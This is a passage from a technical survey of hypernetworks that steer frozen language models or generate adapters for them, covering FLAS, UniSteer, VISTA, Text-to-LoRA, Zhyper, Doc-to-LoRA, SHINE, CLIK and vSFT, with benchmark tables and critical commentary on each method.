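A single transformer block, which Jin and colleagues call a FlowBlock, computes the velocity. A frozen encoder, made of the base model's embeddings and first two layers, processes the instruction. In the block's cross-attention, the queries come from the activations that FLAS is editing, and the keys and values come from the instruction, which is the reverse of HyperSteer's arrangement. Different tokens can therefore draw on different parts of the instruction. The block then applies self-attention to earlier tokens and a feed-forward network. The velocity is the block's output minus its input.

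The FlowBlock has 97.6 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for the 9B model, compared with 2.6 billion and 9.2 billion for HyperSteer. The edits vary a good deal within a text. The average cosine similarity between the edits at two tokens was 0.29, where identical directions would give 1.

### Random flow times and the diversity loss

Training uses the same kind of cross-entropy loss as HyperSteer, with gradients passing back through the frozen layers and then the Euler steps. Jin and colleagues drew the flow time T at random between 0.5 and 2.0 for each training step. If the network were trained at only one flow time, users could not safely adjust T afterwards.

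The target answer is the same for every flow time T, so the loss does not require a stronger effect at longer flow times. In experiments, the effect still grows with T.

A second loss term keeps the edits for different instructions apart. For each example *i* in a training batch, let v̄ᵢ be the velocity at the final step, averaged over tokens. The term is the average of cos(v̄ᵢ, v̄ⱼ) over all pairs with different instructions, so it is 1 if all edits point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues add it to the cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1. They explain that early in training the cross-entropy gives only a weak signal for telling instructions apart, and the field could collapse into one direction that ignores the instruction. However, the term also pushes apart edits that ought to be similar, such as those for legal terminology and employment contracts.

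### How FLAS compares with prompting

With T = 2 throughout, FLAS scored 1.015 on held-out instructions for the 2B model and 1.113 for the 9B model. The held-in scores were slightly higher, at 1.025 and 1.185. Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to consistently outperform prompting on AxBench.

This claim is well supported on the 2B model, where prompting scored 0.762, but not on the 9B model, where it scored 1.091. AxBench does not publish its held-out instructions, so Jin and colleagues set aside 500 of their own and tested on 100 of them. They copied the scores for prompting and HyperSteer from earlier papers, which had used other instructions. On the 2B model, they found that the average for a random sample of 100 is within 0.038 of the average for all 500 about 95% of the time. The lead of 0.022 on the 9B model is smaller than that margin. On the other hand, most of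 the older baselines used the best strength for each instruction, while FLAS used one setting for all.

Jin and colleagues also trained FLAS for Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.960. They compare this with the prompting score for Gemma-2-2B, but that comparison is weak evidence that FLAS would beat prompting on Qwen. An independent retest, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that neither HyperSteer nor FLAS beat prompting on Gemma-2 once it counted a wider range of side effects.

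Some high-scoring answers are also strange. When asked why stars are hard to see in a city and instructed to include numerical references, the steered model claimed that "181,000 artificial lights illuminate the sky at night" and attributed the figure to a US government agency. The number looks invented, but the judge gave the answer full marks for responding to the question and 1.20 overall. The prompted model's plain explanation scored 0 because it left out numbers.

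The number of training instructions mattered for FLAS as it had for HyperSteer. As the training set grew from 9 instructions to 500, 1,900, 5,500 and then 16,000, the held-out score rose at each step. It passed the prompting baseline between 1,900 and 5,500 instructions and had not levelled off at 16,000.

### Which parts of FLAS matter

The table gives held-out scores on Gemma-2-2B after one change at a time to the standard design.

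| Change | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None (three steps, layer 20) | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No cross-attention to the instruction | 0.109 |
| No self-attention | 0.969 |
| No feed-forward network | 0.955 |
| Random initial weights | 0.968 |
| No diversity loss | 0.932 |
| Edit at layer 10 | 1.044 |
| Edit at layer 15 | 0.946 |

Removing cross-attention leaves the controller with no information about the instruction, so the low score is expected. The one-step result is more informative because it still beats HyperSteer by 0.229, more than half of FLAS's total lead of 0.407. The extra steps help, but most of the lead comes from something else, perhaps the separate edits at each token, which none of these tests isolates.

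Jin and colleagues also plotted the paths that activations follow over ten steps. Paths for all instructions start in a shared direction, bend, and then separate. At flow times of 2 and 3, the later velocities had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early ones. They take this as evidence that good edits must be curved. The diversity loss could also explain the pattern, because it acts only on the final step. It pushes the ends of the paths apart but lets their beginnings coincide.

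The edits at each token slow the frozen model down. On the 2B model, Jin and colleagues measured 51.8 milliseconds per generated token with FLAS, compared with 34.1 for the unsteered model. HyperSteer takes 3.5 times as long as the unsteered model to process the prompt, but adds almost nothing per token afterwards. A 128-token answer would therefore take about 4.4 seconds unsteered, 4.6 with HyperSteer and 6.7 with FLAS. Jin and colleagues expect optimised code to roughly halve the slowdown per token.

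### Varying the flow time

Jin and colleagues tested flow times (T) from 0.5 to 4.0. At T = 4, well beyond the training range, each of the three steps is twice as long as the longest in training. On the 9B model, the rating for the desired behaviour kept rising with T, while ratings for relevance and fluency stayed high. Three older steering methods collapsed at high strengths in the same test.

The 2B model did less well. Its rating for the wanted behaviour reached 1.33 out of 2 at T = 4, but fluency had fallen to 0.85. It did much worse without the diversity loss. The behaviour rating then peaked at about 1.05, near T = 1.5, and fluency fell to around 0.2 at T = 4.

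A longer flow time can also partly make up for a small training set. Controllers trained on 500 or 1,900 instructions produced weak effects at low T, and raising T strengthened them substantially. Training on more instructions also mainly raised the rating for the wanted behaviour, while relevance and fluency stayed about the same.

### Learning from activations instead of answers

FLAS and HyperSteer both learn from the frozen model's output. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train a velocity field that takes a text instruction, but they train it only on recorded activations. They run the frozen model on texts from a collection of about 270,000 examples and pair each activation with a description of its text, such as "Be helpful".

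The training method, flow matching, draws a vector of random noise a₀, takes a recorded activation a₁, and picks a point on the straight line between them, aₜ = (1 − *t*)a₀ + *t*a₁. The network receives aₜ, *t* and the description, and predicts a₁ − a₀, the velocity along that line. For example, if a₀ is (0, 0) and a₁ is (2, 4), the halfway point is (1, 2) and the correct prediction is (2, 4). Since the lines between many different pairs pass near the same point, the network learns an average velocity. Starting from noise and following the predicted velocity leads to an activation typical of the description.

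To edit an activation, UniSteer follows the flow backwards from *t* = 1 to *t* = 1 − λ, conditioned on a description of the current text, and then forwards to *t* = 1, conditioned on the instruction. The strength λ determines how much of the original activation remains. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the activation returns to noise before the flow rebuilds it.

This training needs no backward pass through the frozen model, but the loss doesn't measure what the frozen model writes. Activations from helpful texts may differ from those of other texts in ways that don't make a text helpful, and the flow will reproduce those differences too.

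Shi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. On all three models, it was the best of five steering methods at inducing personality traits such as sycophancy, although it led by only about one point out of 100 on the 7B model. On ten AxBench instructions it scored 0.36, 0.74 and 0.68, compared with 0.42, 0.56 and 0.60 for LoReFT, which trains a low-rank edit for each instruction. None of the comparisons includes prompting, HyperSteer or FLAS. Shi and colleagues also do not say that the ten instructions were kept out of training, so these scores can't be compared with FLAS's held-out results.

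A single description can combine several requirements. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage over adding up separate vectors, but the gains were small. When prompts contained ten constraints, UniSteer raised the share satisfied from 5.6% to 6.8% on the Llama model and from 10.4% to 13.1% on the larger Qwen model. With five, it made no difference on the larger Qwen model.

*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni et al., 2026) applies the same idea to image generators. A small network takes an embedding of a phrase such as "Van Gogh style" and outputs a scale and an offset for each number in the generator's activations. For each of these numbers, the loss separately sorts the steered values and the values from images that show the concept, then compares the two lists in order. For instance, steered values of 3 and 1 and target values of 2 and 5 pair up as 1 with 2 and 3 with 5, for an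 average difference of 1.5. Steered and target images don't need to be matched in pairs, but gradients still pass through the frozen generator, as in HyperSteer.

Maiorca and colleagues trained on 610 concepts and tested on 167 held-out ones. HyperTransport about matched LinEAS, which fits an edit to each concept, at making images show the concept (0.280 and 0.278 on one generator, 0.266 and 0.264 on the other). It produced an edit in under 0.3 seconds, while LinEAS took 9 to 16 minutes. Human judges preferred its images to those from prompting about twice as often as the reverse. The controller is about a thousand times smaller than the generator, so a hypernetwork doesn't have to be as large as HyperSteer's when a good encoder has already processed the instruction. Because the encoder here handles both text and pictures, a reference image can serve as the instruction.

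### Steering from a user's values

*VISTA* uses a description of a person instead of an instruction for a given case. A separate value model compresses the person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and the hypernetwork turns these into a steering vector of fixed length. *VISTA* adds this vector at layer 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token. Training minimises the cross-entropy of the person's choices in multiple-choice questions, with gradients passing through the frozen model.

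The experiments used three datasets. The World Values Survey supplied 5,652 respondents from the US and UK, with 848 held out for testing. PrimeX contains the opinions of 858 Americans on topics such as medicine and risk. Food2D simulates users with tastes for spicy or vegetarian food, and random noise in their choices caps accuracy at 66%. For Food2D, the hypernetwork generated a 16-token soft prefix instead of a vector.

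The controls are the most useful part of the design. One replaces the user's 32 numbers with the population average, and another replaces them with a different person's numbers. The table shows percentage accuracy on questions the value model had not been given.

| Input | World Values Survey | PrimeX | Food2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own values | 64.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Population average | 63.3 | 60.9 | 50.4 |
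| Another person's values | 62.6 | 58.0 | 49.4 |
| No steering, user's answers in the prompt | 62.3 | 62.9 | 51.9 |
| Value model alone | 78.9 | 63.2 | 62.5 |

The user's own values beat both controls on every dataset, so the vectors carry information about the individual. On the two real surveys, though, the gains over the population average were only 1.6 and 2.4 points. Steering did much better than putting the answers in the prompt on Food2D, slightly better on the World Values Survey, and about the same on PrimeX.

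In the last row, the value model predicts answers without the language model. The steered model did about as well on PrimeX and Food2D but was 14 points worse on the World Values Survey. Knowing the individual raised the value model's accuracy by 6.2 points over its own population average, but only a quarter of that gain carried over to the steered model's answers. Predicting survey answers therefore doesn't require steering a language model.

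While choosing the design, the researchers also tried HyperSteer's cross-attention. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they found that the best version did not use the question. On validation data, its effect was 5.1 points over another person's values, compared with 4.1 for the best version with cross-attention. This is weak evidence, because only two of the 13 trials used cross-attention and the uncertainty intervals overlap. A possible explanation is that choosing one of a few answer letters requires less adaptation to the prompt than writing a whole response.

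In a test on free text, the hypernetwork generated a soft prefix for each of 686 people from PrimeX, and a judge model classified which side of an issue each resulting text took. These texts agreed with the person's own survey answer 2.7 to 4.3 points more often than texts from the unsteered model or from several kinds of persona prompt. Only 1.2 points came from the user's own values. The rest of the lead remained when the population average replaced those values, so it probably comes from training on people's written explanations of their opinions, which take a side more often than a chatbot does. For a user who opposed a federal role in retirement income, the steered model wrote, "They have no business being involved in retirement income," while the unsteered model listed pros and cons.

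In the multiple-choice test on PrimeX, steering towards inferred values raised accuracy by 11.2 points on questions where the user held the minority view, but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions where the user agreed with the majority.

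## Generating adapters from text

Hypernetworks that generate adapters have to produce millions of numbers, sometimes from texts as short as HyperSteer's instructions.

Some of these systems change behaviour by turning a description of a task or style into an adapter that should make the frozen model act accordingly. Others add knowledge by turning a document into an adapter that should let the frozen model answer questions about the document without the text in its prompt. The same kind of network can do either job, but a network trained for one can fail completely at the other.

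### From a task description to matrices

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates adapters from task descriptions. A text encoder turns the description into a fixed-length vector. The hypernetwork joins this vector to two learned embeddings, one for a layer of the frozen model and one for a weight matrix within that layer. It then computes A and B for that matrix from the combined vector. Batching all combinations of layer and matrix produces the whole adapter in a single forward pass.

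The embeddings let one network serve every layer. The earlier *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) used a separate two-layer network for each layer. Even with sharing, most of Text-to-LoRA's parameters are in its output layer, so Charakorn and colleagues tried three output sizes.

### Three training targets

The most direct target is a set of adapters that already exist. Developers train a LoRA (A\*, B\*) for each of many tasks, then train the hypernetwork H to reproduce it from the description *c*. In its simplest form the loss is a squared distance:

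L = ‖H(*c*) − (A\*, B\*)‖²

Training a hypernetwork to reconstruct existing adapters doesn't require running the frozen model. Charakorn and colleagues report that Text-to-LoRA, trained this way, recovered the benchmark performance of task-specific adapters. This is evidence that a hypernetwork can store a set of adapters, which is easier than producing a good adapter for a new description.

The loss compares the entries of A and B, though, and different entries can produce the same adapter. The earlier adapter with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 3) has the same effect as one with A = (−1, 0) and B = (0, −3), because the minus signs cancel in the product BA. If two similar tasks had these two versions, the squared error would pull the hypernetwork towards their average, which is zero and has no effect.

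The second target is a good answer. The loss is the cross-entropy of a reference answer *y* to a question *x*, with the generated adapter attached:

L = −log p(*y* | *x*; H(*c*))

Gradients pass through the frozen model, as in HyperSteer. This loss falls whenever the reference answer becomes more likely, so the hypernetwork can lower it without using the description much. If most training tasks have single-letter answers, an adapter that always produces a single letter already lowers the loss. The loss also does not count good answers other than the reference as correct.

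The remaining target is the frozen model itself with the text in its prompt. This copy is the teacher. The student is the same model with the adapter and without the text. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, write the loss as

L = (τ²/N) Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

Here pₜ is the teacher's probability distribution for the *t*-th of N answer tokens, and qₜ is the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, sums p · log(p/q) over all possible tokens and is zero when the two distributions are equal. The temperature τ divides the scores before the softmax, so values above 1 make unlikely tokens count for more. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that result.

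Suppose the teacher gives "Thursday" a probability of 80% and "Friday" 20%, while the student gives each 50%. With τ = 1, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Cross-entropy on the single answer "Thursday" would keep pushing the student's probability for that answer towards 100%.

Researchers had already used this loss, under the name context distillation, to train one adapter for each document. Charakorn and colleagues point out that training on a single question risks overfitting, so the usual method has a language model write many questions about the document. Their Doc-to-LoRA moves this work into the hypernetwork's training, which uses thousands or more documents, questions and teacher answers. The trained hypernetwork then needs only a forward pass to generate an adapter for a new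 document.

The student learns directly only about facts that the training questions cover, and it also learns the teacher's mistakes. This is a serious limit for behaviour, because if the teacher ignores an instruction in its prompt, the student learns to ignore it too. Reference answers can come from a better source than the teacher. The systems below differ in architecture and data as well as in target, so we can't tell from their scores which target is best.

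### How much the description contributes

Abdalla and colleagues retrained Text-to-LoRA for Mistral-7B-Instruct on 479 tasks, each with 128 descriptions. They tested it on ten benchmarks not used in training, which cover science questions, common sense, mathematics and programming.

| Method | Average score (%) | Trainable parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 55.8 | – |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 | – |
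| Three solved examples in the prompt | 61.0 | – |
| One LoRA trained on all tasks | 65.4 | 3.4 million |
| Zhyper | 65.9 | 4.2 million |
| Text-to-LoRA | 66.4 | 110 million |
| Hyperdecoders | 67.3 | 55 million |

Text-to-LoRA scored 5.8 points higher than putting the description in the prompt, but a single LoRA that never receives a description came within one point of Text-to-LoRA. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on hundreds of similar tasks, and little from fitting the adapter to the description. The differences between the shared LoRA, Zhyper and Text-to-LoRA were not statistically significant, although ten benchmarks may be too few to detect a small difference. Hyperdecoders scored highest, but it generates a new adapter for every question.

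Generated adapters also scored far below task-specific adapters on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, Text-to-LoRA scored 64.9%, 23 points below the adapter trained on that benchmark.

### A compact factorisation

Zhyper, the system that Abdalla and colleagues propose, avoids generating most of the adapter. It trains one pair of matrices A and B for each weight matrix and shares them across all descriptions. The hypernetwork outputs only a short vector *z*, and the adapter becomes

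ΔW = B diag(*z*) A

where diag(*z*) is a matrix with the entries of *z* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight simple patterns, each made from a row of A and a column of B, and *z* sets the strength of each pattern. If *z* is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), only the first pattern is active. For Mistral-7B, with two matrices adapted in each of 32 layers, the hypernetwork generates 512 numbers, compared with 3.4 million for a complete rank-8 LoRA.

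The saving reduces flexibility, because every description must use the same eight patterns per matrix. In a variant, the hypernetwork generates a full 8 × 8 matrix instead of the diagonal one. This allows more combinations but still reads from and writes to the same directions. The variant averaged 64.3% over several ranks, slightly below the diagonal version's 64.8%.

Abdalla and colleagues say that Zhyper uses up to 26 times fewer parameters than Text-to-LoRA. That figure compares Zhyper at rank 8 with Text-to-LoRA at rank 16. When both use rank 8, Text-to-LoRA has 55 million parameters, 13 times as many as Zhyper.

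### Conditioning on a culture

Abdalla and colleagues also tested whether a description of a culture could replace the description of a task. They took their training data from Reddit forums where people ask questions of a country or region's residents, using up to 30,000 pairs of questions and popular replies from each forum. GPT-4.1-mini described each culture from samples of these pairs, and the researchers added commands such as "Write like a German".

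The adapters were tested on CulturalBench, a set of questions about 45 countries and regions. The easy version has four answer options per question, and the hard version turns each option into a separate true-or-false statement. Countries labeled "unseen" had no forum in the training data.

| Method | Seen countries, easy / hard (%) | Unseen countries, easy / hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 58.6 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 30.5 |
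| Culture description in the prompt | 64.1 / 34.1 | 62.9 / 31.5 |
| One LoRA for all countries | 66.2 / 28.3 | 64.9 / 29.1 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 65.9 / 34.4 | 63.6 / 32.1 |
| Zhyper | 70.2 / 40.4 | 67.8 / 36.3 |

The description matters more here than in the task experiment. On unseen countries, Zhyper beat the shared LoRA by 2.9 points on the easy version and 7.2 on the hard one. On seen countries, Zhyper did as well with an arbitrary code for each country as with a description (70.3% and 40.6%). The descriptions are therefore useful mainly for countries that have no code.

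In a separate experiment that trained on regional forums, Zhyper did best on North America but fell behind the shared LoRA on Oceania, scoring 69.2% against 76.9% on the easy version.

These questions have correct answers, so they measure what a model knows about a culture more than whose values it expresses. A model can know how Germans celebrate a holiday without writing like a German. Abdalla and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit users may not represent their countries and that some of the unfiltered training text may be harmful.

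### Compressing a document of any length

A document can be thousands of times longer than a task description, and a single summary vector would lose most of the document's content. So Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al.) uses a Perceiver, an architecture that turns an input of any length into a fixed number of vectors.

1. The frozen model, Gemma-2-2B in the main experiments, processes the document, which gives an activation for each token at each layer.
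2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to the activations entering that layer. Each query collects a weighted average of information from the whole text, and further rounds of attention refine it.
3. An output network turns each of the eight resulting vectors into one row of A and one column of B, which makes a rank-8 adapter.
4. Doc-to-LoRA attaches the adapter to the last matrix of each MLP layer, and the frozen model answers questions without the document.

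For long documents, the system generates an adapter for each chunk separately and then combines them. Stacking the rows of A₁ and A₂ and placing the columns of B₁ and B₂ side by side gives the product B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, so the effects of the chunks add up. The rank of the combined adapter grows with the length of the document, while the generator stays at 309 million trainable parameters.

Charakorn and colleagues first tested storage alone, by hiding a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in irrelevant text. They trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, in up to eight chunks. At test time, recall stayed near perfect for texts of up to 40 chunks of about 1,000 tokens each, then declined gradually. When the frozen model had the text in its prompt instead, its accuracy dropped sharply beyond its 8,000-token limit. The test requires remembering only one four-digit number, so it provides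 little evidence about storing everything in a long document.

On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, a version trained on real documents achieved 82.5% of the score the model gets with the passage in its prompt. A compression method that shortened the passage to 40% of its length did about as well. Generating the adapter took less than a second, and it performed better than separate context distillation with limited compute. In another experiment, a vision-language model took an image as input in place of the document, and the generated adapter let a text-only model classify the image.

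### Memory tokens

In Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for layer 5 depends only on activations from the layers before it. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator in which late layers can influence the adapters of early ones. It appends 148 learned vectors, called memory tokens, to the document. Qwen3-8B then processes both, with an extra trained LoRA attached only for this step.

The memory tokens' activations from all 36 layers form a 36-by-148 grid of vectors, each containing 4,096 numbers. A small transformer updates the grid, alternating between attention across layers and attention across tokens within a layer. SHINE then splits the updated grid into pieces and uses its numbers directly as the entries of A and B. The grid holds 21.8 million numbers, just enough for a rank-8 LoRA on every attention and MLP matrix, so the generator doesn't need a very large output layer.

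Liu and colleagues first trained SHINE on 6 billion tokens of ordinary text. In half of this training, the frozen model had to reproduce the whole text from the adapter alone. In the other half, the hypernetwork received the text without its last 10% to 30%, and the frozen model still had to produce all of it. They then trained SHINE on questions and answers with cross-entropy. The table gives F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

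| Benchmark | No document | SHINE | Document in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD, texts of about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 37.5 | 84.9 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| MS MARCO v1 | 19.6 | 40.7 | 34.2 |

The adapter carries a lot of the document's content, including on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts. The two wins over the prompt are probably less impressive than they look, because SHINE was trained on questions and answers from MS MARCO and could learn the expected style of answer, while the prompted model had no such training. The drop on longer SQuAD texts is a bigger concern, since long documents are the main reason to remove text from the prompt. A recurrent version for documents of up to 18,000 tokens scored only 32.7 on a long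 version of HotpotQA, compared with 55.9 with the document in the prompt and 27.0 with no document.

SHINE is much faster than training an adapter for each document. On a test with 15 questions per passage, it generated an adapter in 0.3 seconds and scored 55.6. Fine-tuning a LoRA took 29.3 seconds and scored 33.0. Putting the passage in the prompt scored 69.4.

### The generators on the same data

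Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with the same data and frozen model (Qwen3-4B) that they used for their own generator, CLIK. All three produced rank-16 adapters for the MLP matrices. The training passages came from general web text, and the frozen model wrote the questions and long, free-form answers.

CLIK divides the adapter into equal-sized pieces and lets each piece attend to the corresponding pieces in other layers, the other pieces in its own layer, and the document's activations. Removing attention across layers lowered average F1 from 30.0 to 27.6, removing attention within layers lowered it to 19.8, and removing both lowered it to 11.4.

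| Test | Document in the prompt | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average F1, six benchmarks | 50.4 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 30.0 |
| Correct on a made-up fact (%) | 93.8 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 72.5 |
| Follows a document that contradicts a known fact (%) | 84.7 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 56.1 |
| Accuracy kept on unrelated questions (%) | 97.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 |

For the second row, the researchers made two copies of a passage that differed in one invented name or date and asked the same question about both. The frozen model answered only 0.4% of these questions correctly without the passage, so correct answers had to come from the adapter. CLIK got both copies right for 56.3% of pairs, compared with 88.6% when the passage was in the prompt.

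Doc-to-LoRA's average F1 was lower than the 16.8 that the frozen model gets with no document, partly because its answers were too long. The prompt told the model to output only the answer, but on SQuAD the model with Doc-to-LoRA's adapter produced 79.1% of the reference words with a precision of 20.2%, so most of what it wrote was unnecessary. Here the adapter added knowledge but also made the model worse at following a format instruction.

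CLIK's developers ran the comparison, and CLIK used about three times the training compute of the other two generators. Scaling SHINE up to CLIK's size raised its average only to 25.3. CLIK-B, a reduced version of CLIK, reached 26.4 with less compute than any of the others, so compute alone doesn't explain CLIK's lead.

Most of CLIK's generated matrices hardly changed from one document to another, and the document-specific content was concentrated in B for the last MLP matrix. CLIK-B therefore generates only that B and shares the rest, which reduces the output from 21.2 million numbers to 1.47 million. *MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates A for each prompt and shares B. It scored 87.9% on eight common-sense benchmarks with Llama-3-8B, 1.1 points above the best alternative. It had trained on the same benchmarks' training questions, so the result doesn't show how it handles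 a new kind of task.

### Cost compared with a stored prompt

With prefix caching, a document can stay in the prompt without being processed again for every question. The serving software stores the keys and values that attention computed for the document and reuses them. Zhong and colleagues measured the alternatives for documents of 2,048 tokens.

| Method | One-time preparation | Delay per further question | Storage per document | Average F1 |
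| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix caching | 182 ms | 3.7 ms | 288 MiB | 50.4 |
| Compressed cache (SnapKV) | 183 ms | 186 ms | 36 MiB | 39.4 |
| Text shortened fourfold (LLMLingua-2) | 25 ms | 46 ms | under 0.01 MiB | 32.9 |
| CLIK | 427 ms | 3.5 ms | 40.5 MiB | 30.0 |
| CLIK-B | 204 ms | 3.3 ms | 2.8 MiB | 26.4 |

Once prepared, the adapters do not start answering noticeably faster than a cached prompt, but they use less memory. With 32 different documents in use at once, the server generated 8,300 tokens per second with CLIK and 5,200 with full caches. However, shortening the text gave better answers than CLIK and needed almost no storage. SnapKV did even better, though it has to reselect what to keep for each question. Of these methods, CLIK makes sense mainly when users ask many questions about each document, memory is scarce and a sizeable loss of accuracy is acceptable.

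### From a document to a skill

Written skills, such as directions for completing a kind of task, fall between documents and instructions. Like LatentSkill, *Parametric Skills* (2026) trains a hypernetwork to turn skill descriptions into adapters. It starts from SHINE's pretraining and adds three training stages. In the first, the frozen model has to reproduce the skill's text from the adapter.

A model that can recite instructions can't necessarily carry them out. *vSFT* reports a test in which Doc-to-LoRA, a generator trained only to store documents, received the directions for an agent's task. The agent, a model that acts over many steps, almost never succeeded. The generator could steer it only after further training on successful actions.

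### Turning a supervisor's feedback into adapters

In *vSFT*, a supervisor corrects an agent after failed attempts, and a hypernetwork turns the corrections into adapters. The agent is a frozen Qwen3-4B, and the supervisor can be another copy of the same model or a stronger one. One test environment, ALFWorld, is a simulated household that the agent controls through text commands, with tasks such as "put a clean tomato in the microwave".

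One cycle might go as follows, with invented feedback for illustration:

1. The hypernetwork reads the general rules and a few worked examples and generates an adapter. The agent's own prompt contains only the task and what has happened so far in this attempt.
2. The agent finds a tomato, puts it in the microwave without washing it, and the environment reports failure.
3. The supervisor reads the record of the attempt, along with a solved example of another task and its own earlier feedback. It writes a general skill ("wash an object at the sink before placing it") and a reflection on this attempt ("the tomato was never cleaned").
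4. The new feedback joins a queue that keeps only the most recent entries.
5. The hypernetwork reads the rules, the examples and the whole queue, and generates a new adapter. This replaces the old adapter, and the agent starts the task again.

The loop stops at the first success or after ten attempts. To train the hypernetwork, the researchers ran agents with the feedback in their prompts and kept the successful attempts. They then moved the rules and feedback to the hypernetwork's input and minimised the cross-entropy of the successful actions. This resembles context distillation, but the hypernetwork doesn't learn from attempts where the agent ignored the feedback and failed.

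The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates, with Qwen3-4B as both agent and supervisor. Reflexion is an earlier method that puts the supervisor's feedback in the prompt.

| Method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only, one attempt | 57.2 | 18.8 |
| Generated adapter, one attempt | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| Feedback in the prompt (Reflexion), up to ten attempts | 78.8 | 30.8 |
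| Feedback as adapters (vSFT), up to ten attempts | 92.7 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.0 | 44.2 |

Training on ALFWorld, which Reflexion's agent never had, doesn't fully explain vSFT's lead over Reflexion. Fine-tuning the agent on successful attempts and then using Reflexion gave only 83.1%. Extra attempts don't explain the lead over GRPO either, since giving a GRPO agent nine attempts raised its score only to 85.8%. The adapters also helped outside household tasks. Qwen3-4B was better at producing data in a required format when the hypernetwork trained on ALFWorld turned the requirements into an adapter than when they were in the prompt.

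A stronger supervisor at test time helped moderately. Replacing Qwen3-4B with the larger Qwen-Plus raised WebShop success from 49.0% to 50.4%, and GLM-5.1, the best supervisor tested, raised it to 56.0%. When Qwen-Plus wrote the feedback in the training data as well as at test time, success reached 59.8%. The feedback used to train the hypernetwork therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of supervisor at test time.

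Running the loop takes little time after training. One ALFWorld test set took 608 seconds with vSFT and 592 with Reflexion. Training took 54 hours on a single GPU, including data collection, compared with 623 hours for GRPO.

vSFT helps with oversight because its corrections remain readable text. Every adapter starts from the same frozen weights, so a person could delete a bad correction from the queue and regenerate the adapter without it. Updating the previous adapter directly would make bad corrections harder to remove, and may also hurt performance. When Zhong and colleagues fed CLIK's previous adapter back into the generator at each turn of a conversation, without retraining the generator for this, F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2.

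However, the supervisor steps in only after a failure. If an agent completes its task by unwanted means, the loop ends without a correction. Reading the feedback also doesn't reveal everything an adapter does. The researchers generated an adapter from the ALFWorld rules and examples and tested it on unrelated tasks with long texts. The average score fell from 44.3 to 38.6, but scores on individual tasks changed much more. Retrieval of stored values fell from 54.6 to 12.4, while multiple-choice reading rose from 17.8 to 64.3, perhaps because the ALFWorld rules require one-line answers. The household rules don't mention retrieval, so a supervisor would have to test the adapted model to discover the loss.

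## Predicting how the frozen model will respond

A controller edits a frozen model's activations to change the text it produces. The layers between the edit and the output can amplify the edit, shrink it or change its direction, so choosing a good edit requires some information about what those layers do. A *response model* is the controller's prediction of what the frozen model will do under an intervention. It can be implicit in the controller's trained weights, or explicit, as a separate quantity that someone can read and check.

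### Two steps that double a number

Suppose a number *x* passes through two steps. Each step doubles it and adds an edit *u*:

*x*(*k*+1) = 2*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*)

The number starts at *x*(0) = 1 and should end at *x*(2) = 6. Without edits it doubles at each step, going from 1 to 2 to 4, which is 2 short. A controller that ignores the doubling might split the shortfall evenly and add 1 at each step. But the second step doubles the first addition, so the number goes from 1 to 3 to 7.

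Writing out both steps gives *x*(2) = 4 + 2*u*(0) + *u*(1), so the edits must satisfy 2*u*(0) + *u*(1) = 2. Many pairs do, but if we measure the total size of the edits by *u*(0)² + *u*(1)², the smallest pair is *u*(0) = 0.8 and *u*(1) = 0.4. The early edit is twice as large as the late one because it has twice the effect on *x*(2). This pair takes the number from 1 to 2.8 to 6, with a total size of 0.8. A single edit of 2 at the last step also reaches 6, but its total size is 4.

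This calculation requires only one piece of information about the system, the factor 2. In a language model, each step is a transformer block with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the methods below differ in how they obtain an equivalent of that factor.

### What a hypernetwork leaves hidden

A hypernetwork trained on many starting points and targets for this toy system would learn to output roughly 0.8 and 0.4 for the case above. The factor 2 would not appear anywhere as a separate number.

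In HyperSteer, each backward pass measures how the frozen model responds to an edit, but the optimiser uses the measurement for one update and keeps only its effect on the controller's weights. The same is true of interventions trained separately for each behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-STEER*, cite as examples ReFT and BiPO, which trains a constant vector end to end.

After training, such a controller gives no forecast of what a vector will do. If steering fails, the developers can't tell whether the controller misinterpreted the instruction or wrongly estimated the frozen model's response, because they have no forecast to compare with the outcome. They also get no warning that steering will fail before the model starts writing.

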